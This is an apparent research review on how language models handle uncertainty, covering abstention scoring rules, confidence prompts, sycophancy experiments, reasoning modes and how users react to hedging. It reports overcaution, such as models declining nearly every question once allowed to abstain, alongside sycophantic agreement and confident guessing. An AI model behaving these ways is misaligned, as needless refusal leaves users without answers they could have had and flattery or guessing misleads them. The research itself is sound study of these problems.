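With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should say "I don't know". At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 points, so it should answer. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for this target as 2. Using that number would lower the threshold for answering to 67%.

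Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used the same rule. Kalai and colleagues designed their version for the tests that developers use to compare models. Users can also paste it into a prompt, but they rarely specify a threshold, according to the 2026 paper.

In that paper, researchers tested the rule on four leading models of the time. They presented it as a reward, so with a target of 50%, abstaining earned half a point and a wrong answer earned nothing. The table shows the results converted to the scale on which a wrong answer loses one point. The last column shows a different method, in which the model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed.

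| Model | Average score, question alone | With the rule stated | Answered twice, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, but answering twice helped at least as much for three of them. With GPT-5, the second method reduced wrong answers from 44% to 14%, while right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. A user can do this by asking an important question in two separate chats and distrusting the answer if the replies conflict.

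The models also abstained more at higher targets, but not nearly enough. With targets of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Developers could train models to follow confidence targets that users state. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train a single model to follow any such target, but its account of earlier attempts shows how difficult this is. If developers succeed, a user's request will work better because training has changed the model for everyone.

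### Penalties and permission

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that stating a penalty for wrong answers had almost no effect on whether models answered. They let ten models answer or abstain on questions from three tests and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, yet the models kept answering almost everything. Also telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference.

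In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much larger effect by telling three models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. They also tested a longer prompt, called I-CALM, which asks for a confidence score with each answer. It awards 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0.4 for abstaining. It also lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". The questions came from PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts.

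| Model | Prompt | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question alone | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | Permission to abstain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question alone | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission to abstain | 48 | 23 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 |
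| Llama 3 8B | Question alone | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission to abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 |

Simply giving GPT-5 mini permission not to answer nearly eliminated its errors but also halved its right answers. With the same permission, Llama practically stopped answering. OpenAI seems aware of such overreactions, since it says it uses people's custom instructions to teach its models to adapt "without overdoing it".

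Zong and colleagues made the models guess on every question they had declined, to see how many they would have got right. With plain permission to decline, GPT-5 mini had answered only 47% of the questions it would have got right. With I-CALM, it had answered 81% of them. Many of the questions it declined with plain permission were therefore ones it could have answered correctly.

Whether that is too much caution depends on how serious an error is. If an error loses one point, GPT-5 mini scores about 16 points per 100 questions with either prompt, compared with −6 for the question alone. If an error loses three points, as it does with a 75% target, the model scores about 3 with plain permission, −24 with I-CALM and −110 with the question alone. Someone checking drug doses might reasonably prefer plain permission, but it would be useless to someone doing a crossword.

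The points in I-CALM didn't change GPT-5 mini's answers as arithmetic would predict. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have made the model answer only when it was more than 99% sure, but the error rate among its answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 instead lowered the error rate to 28.5%. With that reward, the best policy was never to answer, but the model still answered some questions.

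GPT-5 mini seems to respond more to encouragement to abstain than to the threshold the points imply. This may help explain why the ten models did not respond to penalties when abstaining earned no credit. But Kalai and colleagues found in a small check that penalties and rewards worked about equally well, so harder questions or different models may also have contributed. For users, the safer wording presents "I don't know" as a good answer.

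Newer models answer more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to abstain on. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall and hallucination, but its accuracy is 79%. On the remaining fifth, it must still either guess or abstain.

### Asking for a confidence figure

Users who want an answer to every question can ask for a confidence percentage with each answer, but on hard questions that number may be close to meaningless. Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked the ten models they tested for confidence scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Average stated confidence ranged from 51% to 94%. The typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 47 points for the best calibrated model and 85 for the worst. All ten had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 they would have got by stating 50% every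 time.

The researchers conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty well but fail to act on it. To support this, they calculated how each model would have scored if a program had decided when to abstain by applying the right threshold to the model's stated confidence. With penalties of ten points or more, scores improved for all ten models but stayed below zero. Abstaining on every question would still have scored higher, so inaccurate confidence scores were a large part of the problem on these questions.

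The confidence scores were more useful on PopQA, at least for GPT-5 mini. When Zong and colleagues asked it only for an answer and a confidence score, its Brier score was 0.218. I-CALM improved this to 0.186, so a better prompt can improve calibration as well as abstention. The other two models also improved, but Gemini's 0.326 and Llama's 0.423 were still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always giving 50% confidence.

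Asking GPT-5 mini to state its confidence as a number also apparently helped it separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. When the researchers removed that request from I-CALM, the share of questions the model answered fell from 56% to 25%, and its abstentions became less accurate.

A model's confidence can also rank its answers correctly even when the percentages are too high. Withholding the 44% of answers GPT-5 mini was least sure about would have removed 66% of its errors and kept 82% of its right answers. A company that processes thousands of questions can use such a ranking, but someone who sees a single answer marked "85%" has no other answers to compare it with.

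### Asking for criticism instead of praise

Many users worry more about flattery than about guessing, so they ask the assistant to challenge them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two instructions against sycophancy, "reflective" and "assertive", on two small open models. Each cell of the table lists the results with no instruction, the reflective instruction and the assertive instruction, in that order.

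| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user's unsupported claim or doubt | 57%, 22%, 43% | 51%, 48%, 44% |
| Gives in when the user adds an argument for a wrong answer | 90%, 79%, 90% | 72%, 70%, 75% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test | 62%, 37%, 54% | 40%, 22%, 20% |
| Positive feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems | 49%, 25%, 35% | 42%, 29%, 21% |
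| Agreement when giving personal advice | 92%, 96%, 87% | 98%, 99%, 96% |

The reflective instruction made Llama much firmer against bare assertions but had little effect on Qwen. Neither instruction helped much when the user gave a reason for the wrong answer, as people often do in real disagreements.

Both instructions also reduced accuracy on TriviaQA, where there was no user opinion to resist. The reflective one lowered Llama's accuracy by 25 points. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, hardly changed, so the loss depends on the task. Feedback on people's work became less positive, but that measure doesn't show whether the work deserved praise. Some of the change could be reflexive disagreement, which is no better calibrated than flattery.

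Asking for criticism also had little effect on personal advice, where people may most want criticism. Llama's feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems became harsher, but its rate of agreement with users who wanted personal advice stayed near 90%.

The researchers found a related drawback in four more capable models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, and the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. They measured how often each model changed its answer when another answer came from the user and when it came from an apparently reliable source, such as a textbook. Half of the suggested answers were correct. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made the models resist the reliable sources, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.87. An assistant told "don't just agree with me" may therefore be less likely to accept a correct textbook passage that the user pastes in later.

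Shapira and colleagues argue that this happens because deferring to users is part of a general tendency to update on new information. When they disabled 1,000 of the internal weights that supported sycophancy in each small model, the models also became less responsive to reliable sources. Telling the four larger models that only a private grader would see the answer barely changed how often they followed a user's false belief. If a wish for approval were the main cause, they should have followed it less often.

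That suggests a better instruction than one against flattery. Users could ask the assistant to give little weight to opinions that come without evidence, and to change its answer when the evidence is good. The results don't show how well this would work.

Asking for short replies can worsen the trade-off between resisting pushback and correcting mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model can't finish its reasoning, suppressing its tendency to cave in also suppresses its ability to correct its mistakes after pushback. With enough room to reason, the two behaviors separate, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A custom instruction that combines "be critical" with "be brief" could therefore make an assistant stick to its answers even when they're wrong.

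### Long conversations

As a conversation grows, a custom instruction becomes a smaller part of the text the model processes, and its influence may fade.

There is only indirect evidence that an instruction to give calibrated answers works less well as a conversation goes on. *TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in autism care, cites research showing that sycophancy accumulates over many exchanges. The instruction therefore has more to counteract later in the conversation, though this doesn't show that the instruction itself loses force. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a user's profile had little more than half its usual effect when a long technical conversation separated it from the question. An instruction at the start of a chat could weaken in the same way.

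Researchers could easily test this directly by giving a model the same questions after one, 20 and 100 exchanges, with and without a request for caution, and counting errors and abstentions each time. For now, users are probably better off asking important questions in a new chat than at the end of a long one.

### The knowledge problem

Users must suspect overconfidence before they write an instruction against it, so it matters what makes them suspicious. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people notice flattery. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users noticed it by comparing ChatGPT's replies with what they already knew, checking other sources, or finding contradictions in its replies. One person who relied on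 ChatGPT for a startup proposed deliberately weak ideas and found that it supported them all.

That test only works for someone who can recognize a weak business idea, and beginners often can't. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared novices whose assistant always echoed their beliefs with novices whose assistant corrected them, and concluded that sycophantic assistants mislead novices.

Asking for caution may help most with questions that users can't judge for themselves. Zong and colleagues found that their prompt reduced errors more on obscure facts than on popular ones. But users who don't know the answer are unlikely to notice a mistake that would lead them to ask for caution.

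Users who notice flattery may still not tell the assistant to avoid it. Noshin and colleagues searched for posts containing words related to flattery, and only about 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions against it. They estimated this share by counting keywords, so it doesn't measure how many people had written such instructions.

However, not everyone has to discover the problem themselves. One skeptical user can post a good instruction, and thousands of others who don't know how to write one can paste it into their settings, prompted only by a vague worry or a friend's recommendation.

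A copied instruction may not work on another model, though. Given the same permission to abstain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of questions, Gemini 70% and Llama 0.2%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that researchers had used with GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% when the prompt required complete certainty. An instruction can also stop working when OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, as it regularly does.

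A school or employer can solve more of the problem by building its own assistant on OpenAI's models and putting the request in a system message, which is hidden text that OpenAI recommends developers use instead of custom instructions. The request then reaches every student or employee, including those who trust the assistant completely. Careful behavior becomes the default for them, although they lose it when they use a personal account at home.

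An organization can also test its instruction, which few individuals will do. It could write 200 questions from its own field, ask the model each one with and without the instruction, and count the right, wrong and declined answers. The set should include easy questions, to catch unnecessary caution, and some in which the user suggests a wrong answer or pastes in a reliable correction. The organization would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

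## Do reasoning modes make answers better calibrated?

Extra reasoning can make an assistant right more often without making it any better at recognizing when it is wrong. Suppose a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks an assistant how much to give. If the owner says the dog weighs 22 pounds, the assistant has to convert the weight to kilograms and multiply, and working through the steps makes it more likely to reach the correct dose of 50 mg. If it is unsure of the conversion, its reply should sound less certain. If the owner doesn't mention the weight, the assistant should ask for it, because no calculation can supply it.

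A reasoning mode could therefore improve accuracy, calibration or abstention, and could improve one while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

### How longer reasoning could help or hurt

A reasoning model works through a problem in a written chain of thought before it answers. In the process, it may recalculate a step and catch a mistake, find a second answer nearly as plausible as its first, or find that the question leaves out information it needs.

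In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked one model's confidence through its chain of thought on a question about ancient Athens. The model's answer, Cleisthenes, was correct from the start and never changed. Its confidence rose when the chain of thought brought in his creation of the Council of 500, fell when Pericles came up as a possible answer, and rose again when Pericles was ruled out.

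Reasoning can also make calibration worse. A model that looks only for support for its first answer will usually find some, and may become more certain without being right more often. Training can also discourage abstention. Developers often reward reasoning models for solving problems with known answers, which can favor guessing for the same reason that most tests do. A model trained only on answerable problems also has no chance to learn to point out unanswerable ones.

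### Confidence on questions that have answers

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same foundations. The test used 1,000 questions from each of six collections, two on general knowledge and four on harder academic subjects. With each answer, the models chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons, and had better Brier scores in all 36.

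Some of this improvement comes from higher accuracy. If two models both assign 90% confidence to nearly every answer, the one with more right answers will look better calibrated. The general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, largely avoid this problem because reasoning and non-reasoning models answered similar shares of the questions correctly.

The table compares two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into bands by stated confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. For the last three rows, they edited or removed the reasoning model's chain of thought and had it answer again.

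| Model | TriviaQA: right answers | TriviaQA: calibration error (points) | NonambigQA: right answers | NonambigQA: calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 71.8% | 12.9 | 51.7% | 29.7 |
| Reasoning model | 72.7% | 4.2 | 49.1% | 19.5 |
| Reasoning model, without phrases such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 10.9 | 50.0% | 26.2 |
| Reasoning model, without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 16.1 | 50.0% | 34.1 |
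| Reasoning model, without any chain of thought | 69.7% | 15.0 | 45.7% | 35.9 |

The fourth row supports the worry about one-sided arguments. When the chain of thought contained only the steps that led to the final answer, the calibration error was about as large as with no reasoning. The researchers also made models reason for longer by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, but this did not reliably improve calibration.

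Ordinary models also became better calibrated when their prompt included three examples of this slower, more exploratory style. For GLM-4, the error on TriviaQA fell from 15.0 points to 2.9, though the other two models improved much less. Each experiment compares a model with itself, so differences in training can't explain the gain. The study's other comparison of this kind, between Qwen3 with thinking on and off, is less reliable. The published results for Qwen3 with thinking are identical to those for a different model, QwQ, on every test, which suggests a copying error.

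The reasoning models were still overconfident. They rarely stated confidence below 55%, even on questions they often got wrong. On the hardest non-mathematical questions, the reasoning model in the table had a Brier score of 0.305, which is better than the ordinary model's 0.416 but worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%. All of these models are small and now old.

### Abstention on questions that have none

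The question about the dog of unknown weight comes from *AbstentionBench*, which a team at Meta built from 20 collections containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions leave out essential details, and others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. The team also made new mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in standard problems.

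The team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, which they had trained on, and often made up missing information.

The researchers then varied how long the models could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments). With more tokens, the model s1.1 solved more of the answerable problems, but it got no better at abstaining on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. A DeepSeek model followed the same pattern, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results across its effort settings.

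There is some direct evidence that the reward is the cause. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, published versions of it from each stage of training. In most *AbstentionBench* categories, abstention improved during the earlier stages, when the model learned from example replies and people's preferences. It fell after the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers.

The 24% figure comes from only two models, both from early 2025. A small model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Errors of that size could shift the estimate but are unlikely to explain a decline that appeared across all the collections.

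These results don't contradict those of Yoon and colleagues. Both teams tested models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, but Yoon and colleagues required an answer and a confidence level, whereas the *AbstentionBench* team left it to the model whether to raise a doubt, as users normally do. The *AbstentionBench* team also found more expressions of uncertainty in the chains of thought than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

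Users who read only the final answer can therefore miss a doubt that came up in the reasoning. Asking for a confidence level may recover some of that doubt, but users who only turn on a reasoning mode won't get this benefit.

### What happens in newer models

The best recent comparison is *DeclineCraft* (October 2026), which tested each of 13 models on the same questions with thinking on and off. When the models answered from memory, thinking raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points and lowered the rate of correct abstention by 14 points.

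Many of the lost abstentions became premise denials, in which the model asserts that something the question takes for granted is false. Across 3,404 matched questions, thinking turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 premise denials into abstentions. A premise denial is helpful if the premise is false, but it is a new confident error if the model just hasn't heard of the event. *AbstentionBench* counts premise denials as abstentions, so the decline in abstentions might have been smaller under its broader definition.

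The results were more encouraging when the models first received passages retrieved from a collection of documents. Thinking then raised accuracy by 3.4 points, and correct abstention fell by less than one point on average across all 13 models. It rose by an average of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount in the other seven. These conditions are closer to those of an assistant that searches the web before it answers, so the 14-point decline probably overstates the harm for questions that trigger a search.

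*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found a smaller effect in Qwen models answering medical questions. Thinking slightly improved their accuracy and made them slightly less likely to abstain.

Artificial Analysis publishes the leading commercial models' results on factual questions at several levels of reasoning effort. Its net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting the net score from the share of right answers gives the share of wrong ones. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 are rounded, so each figure derived from them could be off by about a point.

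| Effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| Extra high | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Max | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Raising the effort setting from high to max added about two right answers per hundred questions and hardly changed the number of wrong ones. At all three settings, when the model didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. The comparison doesn't include the lower settings, where the change might be larger.

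Higher effort seems to have done more harm in an earlier model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of Anthropic's report on that model, Mowshowitz writes that higher effort could help but often turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer. The figures for Fable 5.2 show no sign of this between high and max effort. Anthropic may have reduced the problem, or it may arise mainly between low and high effort.

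Differences between models are much larger than differences between effort settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at max effort, didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 92% of the time. The rate for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was 51% at the same effort, and its accuracy was four points higher. But newer models don't always abstain more. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

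Evidence on stated confidence is also mixed. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how confident they were before and after they solved a problem. Solving it often improved calibration, but on logic problems Sonnet's calibration error rose from 34 points to 47. Sonnet also became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 77% to 70% (50% is chance level). The researchers suggest that long reasoning can create false certainty. Because they compared two moments in the same attempt, their result doesn't show what would happen with thinking switched off.

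Estimating quantities is a harder test, since the model can't choose from a list of options. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time, on subjects such as personality scores and health statistics. The ranges contained the true value at most 44% of the time for any combination of model and effort setting. Higher effort had no significant effect on the size of the errors across all the reasoning models, though errors grew in some models and shrank in others. Models without reasoning were about as overconfident as those with it.

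A statistical correction can widen such ranges, but it needs at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject. A company could collect those for its own field, but someone who wants a single estimate for a household budget can't.

### Cost and delay

Even if extra reasoning improved calibration, its cost and delay could keep it from being everyone's default. On the tasks in Artificial Analysis' overall index, GPT-6 Astra costs $0.82 per task at its low setting and $3.26 at max, about four times as much. These tasks include coding and long office projects, so an ordinary question costs far less. The model does perform better with more reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports an index score of 45 without reasoning and 53 at max effort, although the two scores may come from slightly different versions of the index.

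We can roughly estimate the cost and delay of reasoning about a single question from the token budgets in *AbstentionBench*. Astra's list price is $50 per million output tokens. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a speed of 62 tokens per second for Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. At those rates, 512 tokens of reasoning would cost about 3 cents and take 8 seconds, while 4,096 tokens would cost 20 cents and take 66 seconds, a long wait for a simple question such as how long to boil an egg. The estimate combines one model's price with another's speed, and a developer's own costs may be well below its list price.

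Some developers accept this drawback. Kimi K3 launched with reasoning always on and at its maximum level, and its developer promised to add lower settings later. Others vary the amount of reasoning by task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an adaptive mode in which the model reasons for longer when a task calls for it, and developers can set its effort to low, medium, high or max.

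Automatic selection saves money and time on easy questions, but questions with a missing premise often look easy. The question about the dog seems to need one multiplication, so a system that judges difficulty by appearance might answer it instantly. Automatic selection would help with calibration only if it also checked for missing information and false premises.

Prices for a given level of performance are falling. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. But the best models can still become more expensive. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol and, at max effort, about 60% more per task, even though it uses fewer tokens.

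Lower prices make it easier to give everyone some extra reasoning, but they don't shorten the wait. Shorter waits require models to write faster or reach the same result with less text. Astra, for example, matched Claude Fable 5.1's index score with about a third of the output tokens. If prices and waits both keep falling, cost and delay will become weaker reasons to leave reasoning off by default, and reasoning's effect on abstention will matter more.

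### Why a reasoning mode is a poor substitute

A reasoning mode mainly raises accuracy. It can also improve stated confidence, but it often makes models less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions, so it can't replace a calibrated default.

The averages in *DeclineCraft* show how the trade-off might work out for questions answered from memory. If a user asks 100 questions and 20 have no answer, thinking would add about 0.9 right answers among the other 80 and remove 2.8 correct abstentions. If a right answer and a correct abstention are worth the same, thinking does more good than harm only when fewer than about 7% of the questions are unanswerable. That threshold would be much higher in mathematics and programming, where reasoning often raises accuracy by far more than one point.

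Developers may be able to remove the trade-off by changing what they reward. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence twice. A model estimated how likely it was to solve the problem before reasoning, then estimated how likely its answer was to be right afterwards. Calibration improved with little loss of performance.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports in its title that rewarding economical reasoning also helps models decline to answer when a task leaves out necessary information. This fits the finding that forcing models to think for longer didn't reliably improve their calibration. The researchers also ran a small online experiment in which people recognized solvable mathematics problems more easily than unsolvable ones, so some difficulty with missing information may not be unique to language models.

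Both methods change the model, so users can't get the benefit by choosing a higher effort setting. If a developer adopted such training, everyone who used the reasoning mode would get better-calibrated answers. The developer would have to train the instant mode for calibration as well to help people who stayed with it.

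## Would users keep a calibrated default?

Even if a developer trained every mode of its assistant to be calibrated, users might not want calibration. People tend to like answers that agree with them and to rely on answers that sound sure, so they might switch off a careful default or move to a competitor. Switching it off is probably the smaller risk, because few people open the settings menu. Users who dislike the default are more likely to keep it and use the assistant less.

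### How much people prefer agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence, from three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute taken from an internet forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either backed the poster or agreed with the forum, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third, 800 people had an eight-round conversation with an AI about a conflict from their own lives.

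Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had published an earlier version with two of these experiments. The journal article added an experiment in which some participants believed a human had written the reply.

| Effect of a sycophantic reply, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" author | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
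| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Intention to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The replies also affected what people wrote. About 75% of participants who received a critical reply apologized or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who received a sycophantic one. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

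People who prefer a sycophantic assistant may think they're getting good advice. Study participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so their preference doesn't necessarily mean they were choosing flattery over accuracy.

These experiments probably overstate how much a calibrated default would put people off. Participants received either flattering or disapproving replies, in disputes where most people would blame the user. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as approval. A calibrated assistant would side with users when they are right. On general advice questions, the human advisers in the study endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time.

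People's intention to return was also only modestly lower with the critical AI. In the real-conflict experiment, the sycophantic AI scored 0.61 points (13%) higher, which implies that the critical AI averaged about 4.7 out of 7, still above the midpoint.

In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 US adults described a personal problem and briefly discussed it with each of three unlabeled AIs. One agreed with them, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. Asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them. That is well above the third expected by chance, but 227 of the 500 preferred one of the other two.

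People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. All three AIs had the same instructions on tone, so friendliness doesn't explain the result. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that a warmer tone didn't significantly change people's intention to return. Developers therefore can't assume that a warm tone will make up for disagreeing with users.

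A third experiment suggests that users are already accustomed to agreement. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot affirmed their views enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. A popular model with no special instructions had much the same effect as the affirming chatbot.

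All these studies concern personal advice, where people often want support. Someone who asks whether a warranty covers water damage gains little from agreement. For factual questions, evidence on how people respond to expressed uncertainty is more relevant.

### What hedging does to trust

In 2024, *I'm Not Sure, But* reported an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine used first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, but they answered more questions correctly. The commercial difficulty with calibration is that hedges can make a product less impressive to users even when they make it more useful.

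The exact wording makes a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
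| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. For example, "I am sure it's" scored 84%, four points less than "I'm sure it's". But the drop after "I'm not sure" is too large to be noise. People seem to treat that phrase as a reason to ignore the answer, even though an answer with a 50% chance of being right can still be a useful lead.

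A rough calculation shows why it matters how often an assistant hedges. Suppose it answers 100 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on each of 80 and a 50% chance on each of the other 20. On average, it gets 86 right. Suppose also that users rely on 88% of answers that begin "I'm sure it's" and 4% of those that begin "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

| How the assistant words its answers | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on |
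|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure" on all 100 | 76 | 12 |
| "I'm sure" on the 80, "I'm not sure" on the 20 | 67 | 4 |
| "I'm not sure" on all 100 | 3 | 1 |

Selective hedging prevents about eight false beliefs but also keeps the user from forming about eight correct ones, which is worthwhile when errors have serious consequences. Hedging on every answer makes the assistant almost useless, and users who complain about hedging may be thinking of this kind.

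When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, it said it was planning to reduce "preachy or overly cautious" responses, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. This suggests that users were complaining about blanket caution, but it doesn't show that they would welcome selective hedging. Researchers could test this by giving people each of the three assistants in the table for a month and asking which they wanted to keep.

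Developers also have to choose how to display uncertainty, and even a perfectly accurate display can make people less careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several formats in a large experiment. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more but did not help them spot its errors. A single indicator for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their final decisions. Marking uncertainty about how parts of an answer relate to each other led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the markings instead of checking for themselves.

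These effects may be weaker outside the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that experiments test such cues under controlled conditions, while real conversations mix many of them. It cites research showing that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. A hedge that appears with citations may therefore not have the same effect as a hedge on its own.

### High stakes and past mistakes

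People might value caution more when a mistake could hurt them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about using AI for health information on 500 people. One group saw only a generic disclaimer. The others read a series of cards describing either general or health-specific risks. Everyone then viewed the same five sample conversations, on subjects ranging from diabetes to loneliness.

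The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. They also shifted people's preferences between AI and traditional search for medical questions and for help with impairments, presumably toward search. People continued to prefer AI for emotional companionship, whatever they had read.

This fits the idea that people take caution more seriously when the stakes are high, but it is also a problem for developers. If warnings lead people with medical questions to use a search engine instead, a company that is honest about uncertainty loses usage on the questions where caution does the most good. Calibrated answers might reduce usage less because they express doubt about only some answers, so users would still have a reason to ask, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

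Overall, the warnings did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Compared with the disclaimer group, people who knew more about AI felt more confident about this after reading the cards, while people less inclined to think analytically felt less confident. A default that only adds doubt could leave many users unsure what to do. Specific advice such as "Check the dose on the package" would probably help them more than a general warning such as "I may be wrong".

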